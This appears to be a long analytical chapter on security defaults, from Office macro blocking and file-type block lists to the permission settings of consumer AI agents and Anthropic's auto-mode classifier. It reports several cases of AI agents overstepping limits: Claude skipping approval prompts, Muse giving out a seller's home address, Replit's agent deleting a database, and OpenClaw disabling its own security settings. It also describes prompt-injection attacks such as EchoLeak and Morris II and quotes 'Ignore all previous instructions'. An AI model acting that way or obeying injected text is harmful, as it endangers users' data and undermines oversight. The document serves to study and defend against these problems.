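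Proofpoint's percentages, a 66% fall in macro campaigns and a 175% rise in container and shortcut campaigns, don't show whether attacks fell overall, because they start from different numbers. Suppose there were 100 macro campaigns a month at the start, which then fell by 66. If there were also 20 container and shortcut campaigns, those would rise by 35 and the total would fall. If there were 60, they would rise by 105 and the total would rise. The break-even point is about 38 container and shortcut campaigns for every 100 macro campaigns. The most dramatic figure in the report, a 1,675% rise in campaigns using shortcuts, is also hard to interpret without the starting number, since an increase from four campaigns to 71 would produce it.

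Office files' share of HP's total could fall just because another category grew. HP's percentages also include Office files without macros. IBM found that the most common attack in the spam documents it saw in 2023 exploited a flaw in Word's old equation editor that Microsoft had patched in November 2017.

Criminals had nearly stopped using macros by 2023, which is harder to attribute to other causes. Emotet had relied on them since 2014, and Computer Weekly describes criminal groups of every size giving them up. Many computers still had no block, including those with older copies of Office, but a criminal who sends the same email to thousands of companies doesn't know which version each recipient has. Once the block covers most recipients, a macro document is a poor choice for the whole mailing, so people without the block get some protection too.

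Macro attacks have not quite died out. HP (2025) still called macro malware an active threat to organisations with badly configured computers, and HP (2026) detected malicious Excel macros aimed at Spanish speakers in the first quarter of 2026.

### How container files lost the mark

Attackers' first substitutes for macros exploited a weakness in the label that the new default depended on. Windows marks a file that arrives from the internet, but if that file is a container, the files inside need their own marks, and they often had none. Many container formats have nowhere to store the mark, as the security organisation MITRE explains in Dark Reading's *In a Post-Macro World, Container Files Emerge as Malware-Delivery Replacement*.

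Suppose the bookkeeper gets her invoice as an .iso file, a format meant for copies of whole discs. The .iso has the mark. When she double-clicks it, Windows shows the contents as though she had put a disc in the computer, and the spreadsheet inside has no mark. Excel therefore doesn't apply the new block. It shows the old yellow bar, and she can run the macro with one click.

Many criminals dropped the macro and put a shortcut in the container instead. A Windows shortcut normally opens a program the user already has, but it can also tell that program to start malware stored alongside the shortcut. Without a mark on the shortcut, Windows didn't warn users about where it had come from. At least ten groups that Proofpoint follows began using shortcuts after February 2022. More than half of the 15 groups that used .iso files had started using them after January.

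For ordinary archives, whether the mark survived depended on the program that unpacked them. Proofpoint lists .zip among the formats whose contents lose the mark, but Wixey's test results were mixed. The document inside a .zip got a mark when he unpacked it with Windows Explorer, but not when he used a Windows command-line tool. WinRAR and WinZip generally passed the mark on, though sometimes only for certain types of file. The free program 7-Zip couldn't do so until version 22.00, and the option was off by default. Microsoft's block therefore didn't apply to documents unpacked with 7-Zip unless the user had turned that option on in a menu.

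Microsoft fixed its own part of the problem in November 2022 with an update that made Windows pass the mark from a disk image to the files inside it, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft fixes MoTW zero-day used to drop malware via ISO files* (2022). SecurityWeek describes two related flaws in the handling of .zip files that Microsoft patched at the same time. One let a file run straight from the archive without a warning. The other, which criminals were already exploiting, caused Windows to fail when it tried to write the mark to a read-only file. Sophos' *Microsoft patches 62 vulnerabilities, including Kerberos, and Mark of the Web* notes that details of at least one way to bypass the mark had been circulating on Twitter since July.

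Attackers found another gap less than two weeks after the repair. Vumetric's *New attacks use Windows security bypass zero-day to drop malware* (2022) reports a campaign spreading Qakbot, malware that gives criminals a foothold in a company's network, through a flaw that stopped Windows from showing the warning. Will Dormann, the critic of Office's yellow bar, worked out how the flaw suppressed the warning.

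Attackers soon used disk images less. In 2023 .iso files made up only 3% of the containers and archives in IBM's spam data. IBM thinks email filters had learned to block them, since hardly anyone has a good reason to email a disk image. The Windows fix may also have helped, but it's impossible to separate the two effects from these figures.

A missing mark mattered so much because Office treated it as a sign that the file was safe. Microsoft could instead have blocked macros in every file that lacked proof of a safe origin. But that would have stopped macros in many files that colleagues had made, and people had already reacted badly to the false alarms about office servers in 2022.

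### OneNote

OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, comes with Office and lets users embed other files in a page of notes. According to SecurityWeek, researchers warned in 2022 that Windows did not apply the mark to OneNote documents and their attachments, and criminals' use of them then surged. A user who double-clicked an embedded file saw a warning that it could harm the computer but could dismiss it by clicking OK, so criminals again had a document that ran a program after one click, almost exactly what they had lost in Word.

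Several large groups, including Emotet and two distributors of Qakbot, used OneNote in the first three months of 2023. Microsoft responded by replacing the warning with a block. Microsoft's *OneNote blocks embedded files that have dangerous extensions* explains that OneNote no longer opens embedded files of the types that Outlook blocks. A user who needs one has to save it to the computer and open it from there, the same extra step that Outlook's 1999 update required for attachments.

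Microsoft acted much faster on OneNote than it had on macros, where the one-click button had lasted since 2010. IBM saw very little OneNote spam after March 2023 and suggests that Microsoft's block in April was the likely reason, but the dates don't fit. Microsoft scheduled the block to reach ordinary subscribers from 1 May, and companies on the slowest channel in January 2024. As with macros, attackers seem to have moved away from OneNote before most users had the protection. They may have anticipated the block, or email filters may have begun catching the attachments.

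### Links, PDFs and commands that users run themselves

After OneNote, criminals kept changing methods. A group that Proofpoint calls TA570 had once used macros "almost exclusively", according to CyberScoop. By spring 2023 it was sending PDF files with a link to a password-protected archive. The archive held a disk image containing a shortcut that installed Qakbot. Others tried HTML smuggling, in which a web page attached to an email assembles the malicious file on the victim's own computer, so the finished file never passes through a mail filter. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes a pattern in which one group tries a technique and others copy it within weeks or months. No single replacement for macros had emerged.

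IBM found that the most durable shift was towards links, either in the email itself or in an attached PDF. A company can block every disk image and lose almost nothing, but blocking every email with a link or a PDF would disrupt too much ordinary work. Macros went unblocked for twenty years for the same reason. ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat* reports that links have since passed attachments in Proofpoint's data too.

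Some of those links lead to pages that persuade people to run a command themselves, a technique known as ClickFix. The page shows a fake error message or a fake check that the visitor is human. It then offers a "fix", which is to copy a line of text and paste it into a part of Windows that runs commands. Running that line downloads malware. IT Brief UK reports that TA584, a group whose break-ins can lead to ransomware, started using ClickFix in 2025.

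The defences described so far do little against this, because there is no attachment for Outlook to block, no document for Office to check, and the user enters the command themselves. The method also casts doubt on the reasoning behind the 2022 block, that most people would give up on a longer procedure. ClickFix requires several unfamiliar steps too, and a group that makes its living from break-ins would hardly have adopted it if nobody followed them. Extra steps surely still put many people off, but they work less well when the attacker supplies the instructions and a plausible reason, as the "Enable Content" documents had done for years.

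### Whether total harm fell

No one in this account counted infected computers or losses before and after the block. The figures above cover campaigns and emails, which are only attempts, and a change of method can affect both the number of attempts and how often they succeed.

There is plenty of evidence that some of the harm shifted to other routes. The groups that had relied on macros kept operating. In 2023, IBM observed several campaigns by TA577, one of the largest of these groups, that ended in Qakbot infections. Such infections have led to Black Basta ransomware attacks. After a disruption that August ended its use of Qakbot, TA577 switched to other malware.

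In February 2022, Kevin Beaumont estimated that about a quarter of ransomware intrusions began with macros. If he was right, a perfect block would have prevented at most about that share, and only if every criminal who lost macros gave up. Most of them evidently tried something else, so the real effect on ransomware must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Blocking macros probably still had some effect. For years criminals could have used disk images, shortcuts or OneNote files, but most chose macros, presumably because macros worked better or took less effort. Forcing them onto their second choice should have made their attacks harder or less successful. Wixey points out that the substitutes often need a longer chain of steps, and each step gives security software another chance to detect the attack. A macro document needed one or two clicks, but in one case that Sophos investigated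 in August 2022, the victim had to follow a link to a file-sharing site, download a virtual hard disk, open it and click a shortcut, which started a script that started the malware.

The block also made defenders' work harder, because security teams that had spent years learning to recognise one kind of attack now had to learn new ones every few months. Proofpoint says that the more sophisticated groups have the time and money to keep experimenting, so the block may have hurt small criminals more than the ones who do the most damage.

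IBM concludes that the changes of 2022 and 2023 altered the threat landscape "for the better". That seems right, because the block closed the easiest route into an office computer, including for people who never changed a setting. But the number of break-ins it prevented is unknown.

### ActiveX and more blocked attachments

Microsoft has continued to tighten its defaults. In April 2025 it disabled ActiveX controls, small programs that can be embedded in Office documents and web pages, by default in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio. These applications had previously asked users whether to run the controls. Patel (2025) explains in *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365* that Microsoft made the change because attackers could trick people into saying yes.

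Although the new setting is called "Disable all controls without notification", Office does show a bar saying that it has blocked the content. The bar offers an explanation but no button to run the ActiveX control. To run one, a person has to turn the old prompt back on in the Trust Center, a set of menus for security settings. This brings the prompt back for every document, even if the person needs only one old form, whereas unblocking a macro file affects only that file.

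In the first comment under Patel's post, a customer asked how to find out where their organisation used ActiveX. An administrator who doesn't know that has to either turn the prompt back on for everyone or leave it off and wait for complaints.

Outlook's list of blocked attachment types has also kept growing. In July 2025, Microsoft added two file types to the list shared by Outlook on the web and the "new Outlook" for Windows. Microsoft's *Update to Default blocked file types in Outlook web* (2025) names them as .library-ms and .search-ms, which Windows uses for collections of folders and saved searches.

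The latest additions are .msix and .msixbundle, two file types that install programs. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft will block two Windows installer formats in Outlook from November*, reports that Microsoft announced the block on 5 October and planned to introduce it in the first half of November. The date then appears to have slipped, because on 3 December Touil (2026), in *Outlook Blocks .msix Attachments by Default From December*, gave the start as December 2026. Classic Outlook for Windows is exempt for now, according to WinFuture's *Neues Outlook* (2026).

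Microsoft designed .msix to be safer than older installers. Every package needs a valid digital signature, and Windows limits its access to the rest of the system. WinFuture suggests this may be why Outlook let the format through for so long. But four groups spread malware through a feature that let web links start an .msix installation, and Microsoft switched that feature off in December 2023.

### A list of what is forbidden

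The list of blocked file types began with 38 in June 2000 and had 71 a few years later. Microsoft's *Changes to File Types Blocked in Outlook on the web* (2019) records most of the later additions for Outlook on the web.

| Date | Types added |
|---|---|
| Before September 2019 | 104 types already on the list |
| Autumn 2019 | 38 more, including Python and PowerShell scripts |
| April 2020 | .apk, .appx |
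| End of May 2022 | .iso, .img, .cab, .application, .bgi |
| July 2025 | .library-ms, .search-ms |
| December 2026 | .msix, .msixbundle |

A list of blocked file types lets through every type that nobody has yet thought to block. Outlook on the web blocked .iso files only after many criminals had started using them. It blocked .appx installers in 2020 but left .msix, the format that replaced them, unblocked for more than six years. Both gaps were foreseeable. Sophos' *Outlook on the web bans a further 38 file types* (2019) prints Gmail's list at the time, which already included .iso, .appx and .msix, although it had only 44 entries to Outlook's 142.

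The alternative is to list what is allowed. An email program could accept documents, pictures, PDFs and a few other common types, and refuse the rest until an administrator adds them. Such a list would have stopped .iso and .msix attachments without anyone having to predict that attackers would use them. Microsoft's own notices support this approach. In each one, the company says that people rarely use the newly blocked types and that most organisations will notice nothing. If that is true of each obscure type, it is probably true of most of them together.

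The objection from 2000 probably still has some force. Sue Mosher was surprised then by how many businesses exchanged program files and databases, and a rule that refuses every unusual format will block many small groups that each have a good reason to use one. They would have to ask an administrator for an exception, and home users don't have an administrator. Microsoft's current method spreads that disruption over decades and lets companies exempt a file type before the block takes effect.

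An allowed list also would not have stopped the later attacks, because it would have included PDFs, links and .zip files. Both kinds of list rely on the file extension, which the sender chooses. For people who need to send an .msix file, Microsoft recommends putting it in a .zip, sharing a link, or renaming it to something like .docx and having the recipient change the name back. It gave much the same advice in 2000. Having to rename the file gives the recipient time to think, but a criminal can email the renaming instructions as easily as a colleague can.

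## 2025 to 2026: The permissions consumer AI agents ship with

An AI agent's default permissions control what it may do with a person's mail, files and accounts. That is a much broader scope than Outlook's list of blocked file types, which only determines which attachments a user can open.

The bookkeeper could get help with her invoices from several kinds of agent. The simplest is a chatbot, such as Claude or ChatGPT, that she connects to her mailbox. Once she signs in to her email provider and approves the connection, the chatbot can search her messages and draft replies without having her password. A browser agent clicks and types in a web browser as a person would, so it can use any site she has signed in to there. ChatGPT's agent mode does this in a browser on a remote computer. A desktop agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork or OpenAI's Codex, works with the files on her own computer.

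She could also install and run a personal agent herself. The best known is OpenClaw, a free program that appeared in November 2025. It can run commands, read files, use her email and calendar, and act on a schedule while she is away. People extend it with skills, which are written instructions for a task, sometimes packaged with programs. Meta's Muse, which appeared in September 2026, is also a personal assistant but runs on Meta's computers.

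### What seven agents do by default

The table below draws mainly on Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission*. In late May and early June 2026 they opened new accounts with five agents, granted each a few permissions where they could, and tried the same tasks under every available setting. The details of Codex's sandbox come from *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), a survey that relies on vendors' public documents up to April.

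The information on Muse comes from Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) and the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. The OpenClaw row reports what happened when Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues attacked OpenClaw in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Vendors change these settings often, so each row has a date.

| Agent | Does without asking | Asks about | Refuses | Who can change this |
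|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot (June 2026) | Some actions that a hidden review approves, such as drafting an email | Other actions in connected services | Actions the user has set to "Blocked" | The user, for each permission, but not the hidden review |
| Claude Cowork (June 2026) | Works in folders the user has already opened to it | Access to a folder, deleting files | Access the user declines | The user, who cannot withdraw access from an old session |
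| ChatGPT, ordinary chat (June 2026) | Nothing that needs a permission | Every action that needs a permission | An email worded like a prompt injection | Nobody, though the user can disconnect a service |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (June 2026) | Browses and opens Gmail | Purchases and similar steps, according to OpenAI | No refusals in the tests | Nobody, as it has no permission settings |
| Codex (spring 2026) | Works inside its sandbox | Steps outside the sandbox | Network access, until the user allows it | The user, for a whole session |
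| Muse (September 2026) | Whatever Meta's checking system allows | Money transfers, purchases, sending email | Whatever the checking system blocks | The user, by service or task |
| OpenClaw (May 2026) | Carried out all 16 test attacks | No prompt stopped an attack | None of the attacks | The owner, and the agent itself |

ChatGPT's two modes have nearly opposite defaults. In ordinary chat, Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off permission prompts or approve an action in advance. In agent mode, they found nothing to approve or deny, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although ordinary chat had required their permission for that.

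Perhaps the tests never reached any of the sensitive steps where OpenAI says the agent pauses, or the product had changed. Either way, the mode with fewer prompts is the one that browses the web, where strangers can post anything.

### Frequent prompts or hidden review

All the agents that Michael and Roesner tried, except ChatGPT's agent mode, relied at least partly on asking the user. The usual alternative, review by another model, was sometimes hidden from the user.

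A user who chooses Claude's "Needs approval" setting would expect a prompt every time, but Claude sometimes created an email draft without one. The only other settings are "Always allow" and "Blocked", so no setting guarantees a prompt every time. In the browser's log, the request carried a label marking approval as unnecessary. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. They reproduced the behaviour on at least three occasions in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

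Skipping the prompt was sensible in itself, because the user had asked for the draft and a draft does no harm until someone sends it. But a user who sees "Needs approval" will assume that the agent hasn't acted unless it has prompted them.

Codex handled this better because its automatic review has a visible switch, which is off by default. However, the switch applies to every tool in a session at once. ChatGPT's hidden checks made it stricter than its settings indicated. For example, it would not send an email that the user had asked it to send, which contained the words "Ignore all previous instructions".

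Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems that researchers had proposed for letting users control an agent's permissions. They found three aims that recur in this work:

- **Little effort for the user.** Twelve systems let people state their wishes in ordinary language, or predict them from the task or from earlier choices.
- **Precisely defined rules.** Eleven express permissions in a formal language, so that a rule has only one meaning.
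- **Predictable enforcement.** Twelve check each action with ordinary code instead of a model, so the same action always gets the same answer.

None of the 21 fully achieves all three. In the bookkeeper's office, for example, ordinary code can enforce a rule that the agent may send files only to the firm's accountant, and text hidden in an invoice cannot override it. Somebody has to write that rule, though, and another for each new correspondent. If a model writes the rules or judges each action, the bookkeeper has less to do, but hidden text may be able to influence the model.

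The commercial products did better than the research systems in one respect. Most let users change their minds about permissions later, while only six of the 21 research proposals clearly do. Claude Cowork was an exception. A new session starts without the old permissions, but an earlier session stays in the app's history and keeps its access if the user reopens it. Michael and Roesner found no way to remove that access permanently except by uninstalling the app or, where the operating system allows it, revoking the access there.

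The study covers products from only two companies and was done without access to their internal workings. It is a good guide to what a user would have encountered in June 2026, but not to agents in general.

### Permissions that widen and rarely shrink

Wang and colleagues looked at a larger set of 21 products, though many are tools for programmers or large companies. Fifteen ask for approval while they work. Sixteen let someone set boundaries in advance, such as which folders or websites the agent may use, and 14 let someone write rules for the agent. Many products do all three.

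They sort default permissions into four groups. An open default allows everything until the user restricts it, as in the programming tool Aider, which has no sandbox. A closed default forbids whatever the user hasn't allowed, and Codex comes close to this. The other two groups fall between these. Under a partial default such as Cursor's, the agent may edit files freely but must ask before running commands. A tiered default differs between layers of the same system.

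Wang and colleagues blame open defaults for every public incident they collected. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because two of their three examples are modes called "YOLO" and "Auto-Run", which let an agent work without approvals. A person who turns off the prompts has made a choice, and better defaults might not have prevented that choice.

Agents can also gain permissions after the first day. Many offer an "always allow" button beside the ordinary one, and each click adds a permission that nothing later removes. Suppose a bookkeeper's agent keeps asking to read her customer folder, so she clicks "always allow". A week later she does the same for sending email. Both decisions save her time, but together they let the agent send the customer files to a stranger without asking her if an invoice contains hidden instructions to do so.

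Office's "Enable Content" button applied to one file at a time, whereas an agent's "always allow" option can approve every action of a given type, whatever prompted the agent to take it.

Wang and colleagues found no product that shows users how far permissions have grown during a session. In their main text, they count only two systems, Cursor and OpenClaw, with any way to narrow permissions again, though their appendix adds that Claude Code users can edit a settings file. They also write that people rarely narrow permissions in practice. This is plausible, since few people change any setting, but the survey contains no data on users.

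Wang and colleagues are more reliable on the number of prompts. Asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to reorganise part of a program can produce dozens of prompts from a single request, one for each file it changes and each command it runs. They compare this with browser warnings and state that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them, but the work they cite for that figure is about security analysts and false alarms. Akhawe and Felt had measured lower click-through rates in both Firefox and Chrome.

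A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts without relying on a model to judge each action. The agent can act freely inside it, and the user sees a prompt only when the agent tries to reach outside. According to a figure from Anthropic that the survey repeats, this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The sandbox must still have the right boundaries, because if it contains the customer files and an internet connection, the agent can leak the files without leaving it.

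Users can also write instructions in plain language, such as "never email customer files to anyone". In several products, including Claude Code and Cursor, only the agent's model enforces these instructions, so a prompt injection could override them. Developers and administrators can write rules that ordinary code enforces, which leaves the people who know least about security with the weakest protection.

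In April, Wang and colleagues wrote that no product relied on a model alone to determine whether an action was safe. Michael and Roesner's experience with Claude two months later was already hard to reconcile with that claim, and automatic review spread further during 2026.

### Sixteen attacks on recommended settings

Pirch and colleagues tested how self-hosted agents behave when their owners follow the recommended setup. They installed OpenClaw and three similar programs on separate virtual machines and restored each machine to its original state before every attack. They judged each attempt by what the agent did to the system rather than by its replies, and counted an attack as successful if at least one of three attempts worked.

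The attacks came from a malicious skill or from someone whose messages the agent already accepted. Some were impossible on agents that lacked the feature the attack needed.

| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, easy to use | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
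| IronClaw | A reimplementation that puts security first | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A deliberately small program | 7 | 8 | 1 |

OpenClaw gave an attacker passwords from the owner's home folder and let the attacker rewrite its code. It also changed its own configuration file to turn off security measures, much as Melissa had switched off Word's macro warning. IronClaw's configuration was vulnerable too, but NemoClaw's was protected because it is kept in a part of the system that the agent cannot alter.

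Sandboxing made the largest difference. OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks in that category succeeded. Nanobot blocked all five, but only because Pirch and colleagues had turned its sandbox on, as its documentation recommends. The sandbox works only on Linux, so the developers leave it off by default to keep the program the same on Windows and Macs. Someone who installs Nanobot without changing its settings would therefore be less safe than the table suggests.

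The 16 attacks aren't equally serious. All four agents sent messages to outsiders on an attacker's instructions. All four also let one user obtain a secret that another user had given them, but this matters only when several people share an agent. Pirch and colleagues also count it as a successful attack when someone gets an agent to open an arbitrary web address, which many owners would consider part of its job.

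The choice of model also matters. The main tests used Qwen, an open model from China. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the OpenClaw attacks on models from Google and OpenAI, several failed with their original wording, though a substantial share still worked. The results for IronClaw hardly changed. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked up another user's secret but blacked out part of it before replying.

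Their results also cast doubt on surveys of documentation. According to its documentation, OpenClaw belongs to Wang and colleagues' tiered group and denies agents access at one layer. Pirch and colleagues found large gaps between the security OpenClaw's developers describe and what the program does. One built-in check was supposed to detect a risky command in program code but missed it whenever the command continued onto the next line.

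The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, notes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the possible damage grows with the permissions a user grants, and wants users to know how to manage them. But Pirch and colleagues argue, in effect, that the product should be secure by default, because average users can't be expected to have the expert knowledge that stricter settings require. The evidence on defaults supports Pirch and colleagues, because better guidance does not reach people who never look at the settings.

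### Incidents outside the laboratory

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, one of the first serious flaws in a widely used assistant. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email and put confidential information into the web address of an image. Loading the image sent that information to the attacker.

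The employee did not have to open the email or approve anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. A permission prompt before sending email would not have helped, because the data left through an image, and few designers would think to ask permission before displaying one.

The next month, an agent from Replit, a company whose software builds programs for its users, deleted a live database, though nobody had attacked the agent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task, which was more access than the task required.

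OpenClaw's skills attracted criminals. In February 2026, VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones, according to Pirch and colleagues. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills, so the malicious share may be small, but we can infer little from that about how many people installed them. A skill is about the closest thing an agent has to a macro. It is a file of instructions from a stranger, and the agent's owner usually wants it for some ordinary purpose.

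Muse caused trouble even without malicious instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises a Guardian account of a man named Usman, who asked about a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The seller, Matt Robb, had recently activated Muse, which answered Usman at once, agreed a price and gave him Robb's home address in Toronto. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside, Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Robb was not at home and knew nothing about the sale. Usman gave up after 20 minutes.

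Robb, a technology reviewer, told The Guardian that he had entered the address as a pickup location but had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, treats the case as a question of how much access such agents should have. The case also raises the question of what a permission covers. A person who enters a pickup address presumably expects a buyer to see it, but only after agreeing to a sale.

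Muse already had a separate program, Sentinel, for catching risky actions. Axios describes how it allows each proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the user. According to Mathrubhumi, Sentinel stops Muse before it transfers money, buys something or sends an email. A Marketplace message is none of these, which may be why Robb saw no prompt. If so, Sentinel has the same weakness as Outlook's list of blocked file types, since it catches only the kinds of action somebody thought to include.

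None of these incidents spread from one agent to another, although researchers have shown that a prompt injection can. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a message that made an AI email assistant copy it into replies, which carried it to other people's assistants. They ran it only in a test environment. The permission studies by Michael and Roesner, Wang and colleagues, and Pirch and colleagues describe no such outbreak in ordinary use, but they were not designed to look for one.

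An outbreak like Melissa's would need many agents that read strangers' messages and can send messages without approval. ChatGPT's ordinary chat and Muse both ask before sending email, which would hinder such an outbreak. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, agents sent messages to outsiders when an attacker told them to.

### Apple's plan for Full Disk Access

An operating system can limit what an agent reads even if the agent's own permissions fail. On a Mac, apps normally cannot open a user's mail, messages or browsing history. A user can lift this restriction for an app by turning on Full Disk Access, a setting Apple says it created so that backup programs could work. The setting covers all protected folders, so an agent that needs one protected file gets access to all of them.

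In early October 2026, Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant (Bell, 2026, *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*). Apple said that some developers were using the setting in ways that exposed people's data without their full understanding, and that more capable agents would increase the risk. Users will be able to grant this access only through "very explicit user action", according to the announcement quoted in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* (Moren, 2026).

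Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, thinks the announcement was clearly a response to the journalist Jason Aten, who had written that Muse read and uploaded his private messages without permission. Meta answered that Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a separate connection to the Messages app. Aten said he had declined that connection but later found it switched on. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Heer found Aten's description confusing, and it remains unclear whether Muse ignored a refusal or Aten allowed more than he realised.

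Apple has not explained what the new controls will be. Heer notes that they could just be a sterner warning, but doubts that Apple would announce such a minor change in advance. A sterner warning would probably do little for someone who has already decided to install an agent and is following its setup instructions. Users already have to open the settings to grant Full Disk Access, and victims of ClickFix pages followed longer instructions than that. Separate permissions for mail, messages and files would help more, because a user could then give an agent one folder without giving it everything else.

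Tighter control would also have drawbacks. Heer uses Full Disk Access for disk utilities, a drawing program and the Mac's command line, and doesn't want each of them to ask for permission repeatedly. Heer also worries that Apple will exempt its own assistant. In macOS Golden Gate, Siri and Apple Intelligence can use the data in a person's apps unless that person excludes each app, so Apple's own software runs silently by default while a competitor's agent has to ask for permission.

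## 2026: Automatic review replaces permission prompts

Unlike Apple, which planned to make one permission harder to grant, Anthropic stopped asking users for most permissions. In August 2026 it made automatic review, which it calls "auto mode", the default in its programming agent, Claude Code. The reviewer that replaced the prompts lets most actions through, whereas Microsoft had replaced its macro prompt with a block.

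### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as an optional preview for Team plans. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Releases Mac Computer Use and Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) dates the release to 23–24 March, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* adds that an administrator had to approve the feature first. At the time, Anthropic advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage.

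On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch. Enterprise customers and those who used Claude through a cloud provider still had to turn auto mode on themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's current documentation, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode for those customers too. Sessions in organisations with Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

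In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again starting with Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched. The October change brought automatic review to people like the bookkeeper, who use Claude for mail and documents. But Anthropic notes that the test results it published in August are specifically for Claude Code.

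### How auto mode decides

Claude Code puts each action through a fixed series of checks, which Anthropic's documentation describes:

1. If the user or an administrator has written a rule about the action, Claude Code usually follows it. A rule can allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. Without such a rule, Claude Code allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the folder where the agent is working. It makes an exception for sensitive files, such as those that hold its own settings. It also asks the user the first time the agent reads a file outside the folder.
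3. Nearly everything else goes to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes most commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision to allow or block each action, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it more carefully. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had flagged.

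The classifier sees the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier because they might lead it to approve an action it would otherwise block. Anthropic also hides the files and web pages the agent has read, because they may contain a prompt injection. A separate scanner checks those files and pages and warns the agent if something looks suspicious.

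Suppose the bookkeeper's app works the same way, and she gets the invoice with the hidden line about her customer files. The classifier receives her request to sort the invoices and a tool call that would email the files to an unfamiliar address, but not the invoice itself. It should block the email because she never asked for it, and the hidden line can't affect that decision. The drawback is that if she asks the agent to reply to the address on an invoice, the classifier can't check which address the invoice gives.

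The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier allows other normally blocked actions if the user has asked for exactly that action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "force-push this branch" does.

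If Claude Code recognises a command that would delete something like the user's whole home folder, it asks the user to approve the command rather than leaving the decision to the classifier. In a terminal, the prompt counts down for two minutes, and Claude Code refuses the command if the user hasn't answered by then.

Auto mode also suspends overly broad permissions that users have granted. For instance, a rule that allows every Python command would let an agent do almost anything without review, so Claude Code ignores it until the user leaves auto mode. Narrower rules still apply, and the actions they allow skip the classifier. Claude Code also ignores classifier rules stored in a project's folder, because otherwise a stranger's project could loosen the rules the classifier applies.

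After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Approving the next prompt turns auto mode back on.

### What the approval rates show

Anthropic's first argument against permission prompts is that people rarely refuse them. It initially reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading.

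The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because most of the requests were probably harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer examines each request it receives and still approves about 99% of them. A high approval rate is worrying only if people also approve the dangerous requests.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that people pay attention when they can see what a decision means for their work. But users often reject a plan just because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

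Users had also been removing the prompts themselves. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. These users are mostly programmers, a group that Jared Spool had found far more willing than others to change settings. Without automatic review, their commands would often have run with no review at all.

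Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change. Agents that don't stop for approval can work for hours, and Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers did programming tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if a tester approved it.

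| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having a human also check everything auto mode allowed would therefore have improved the result very little.

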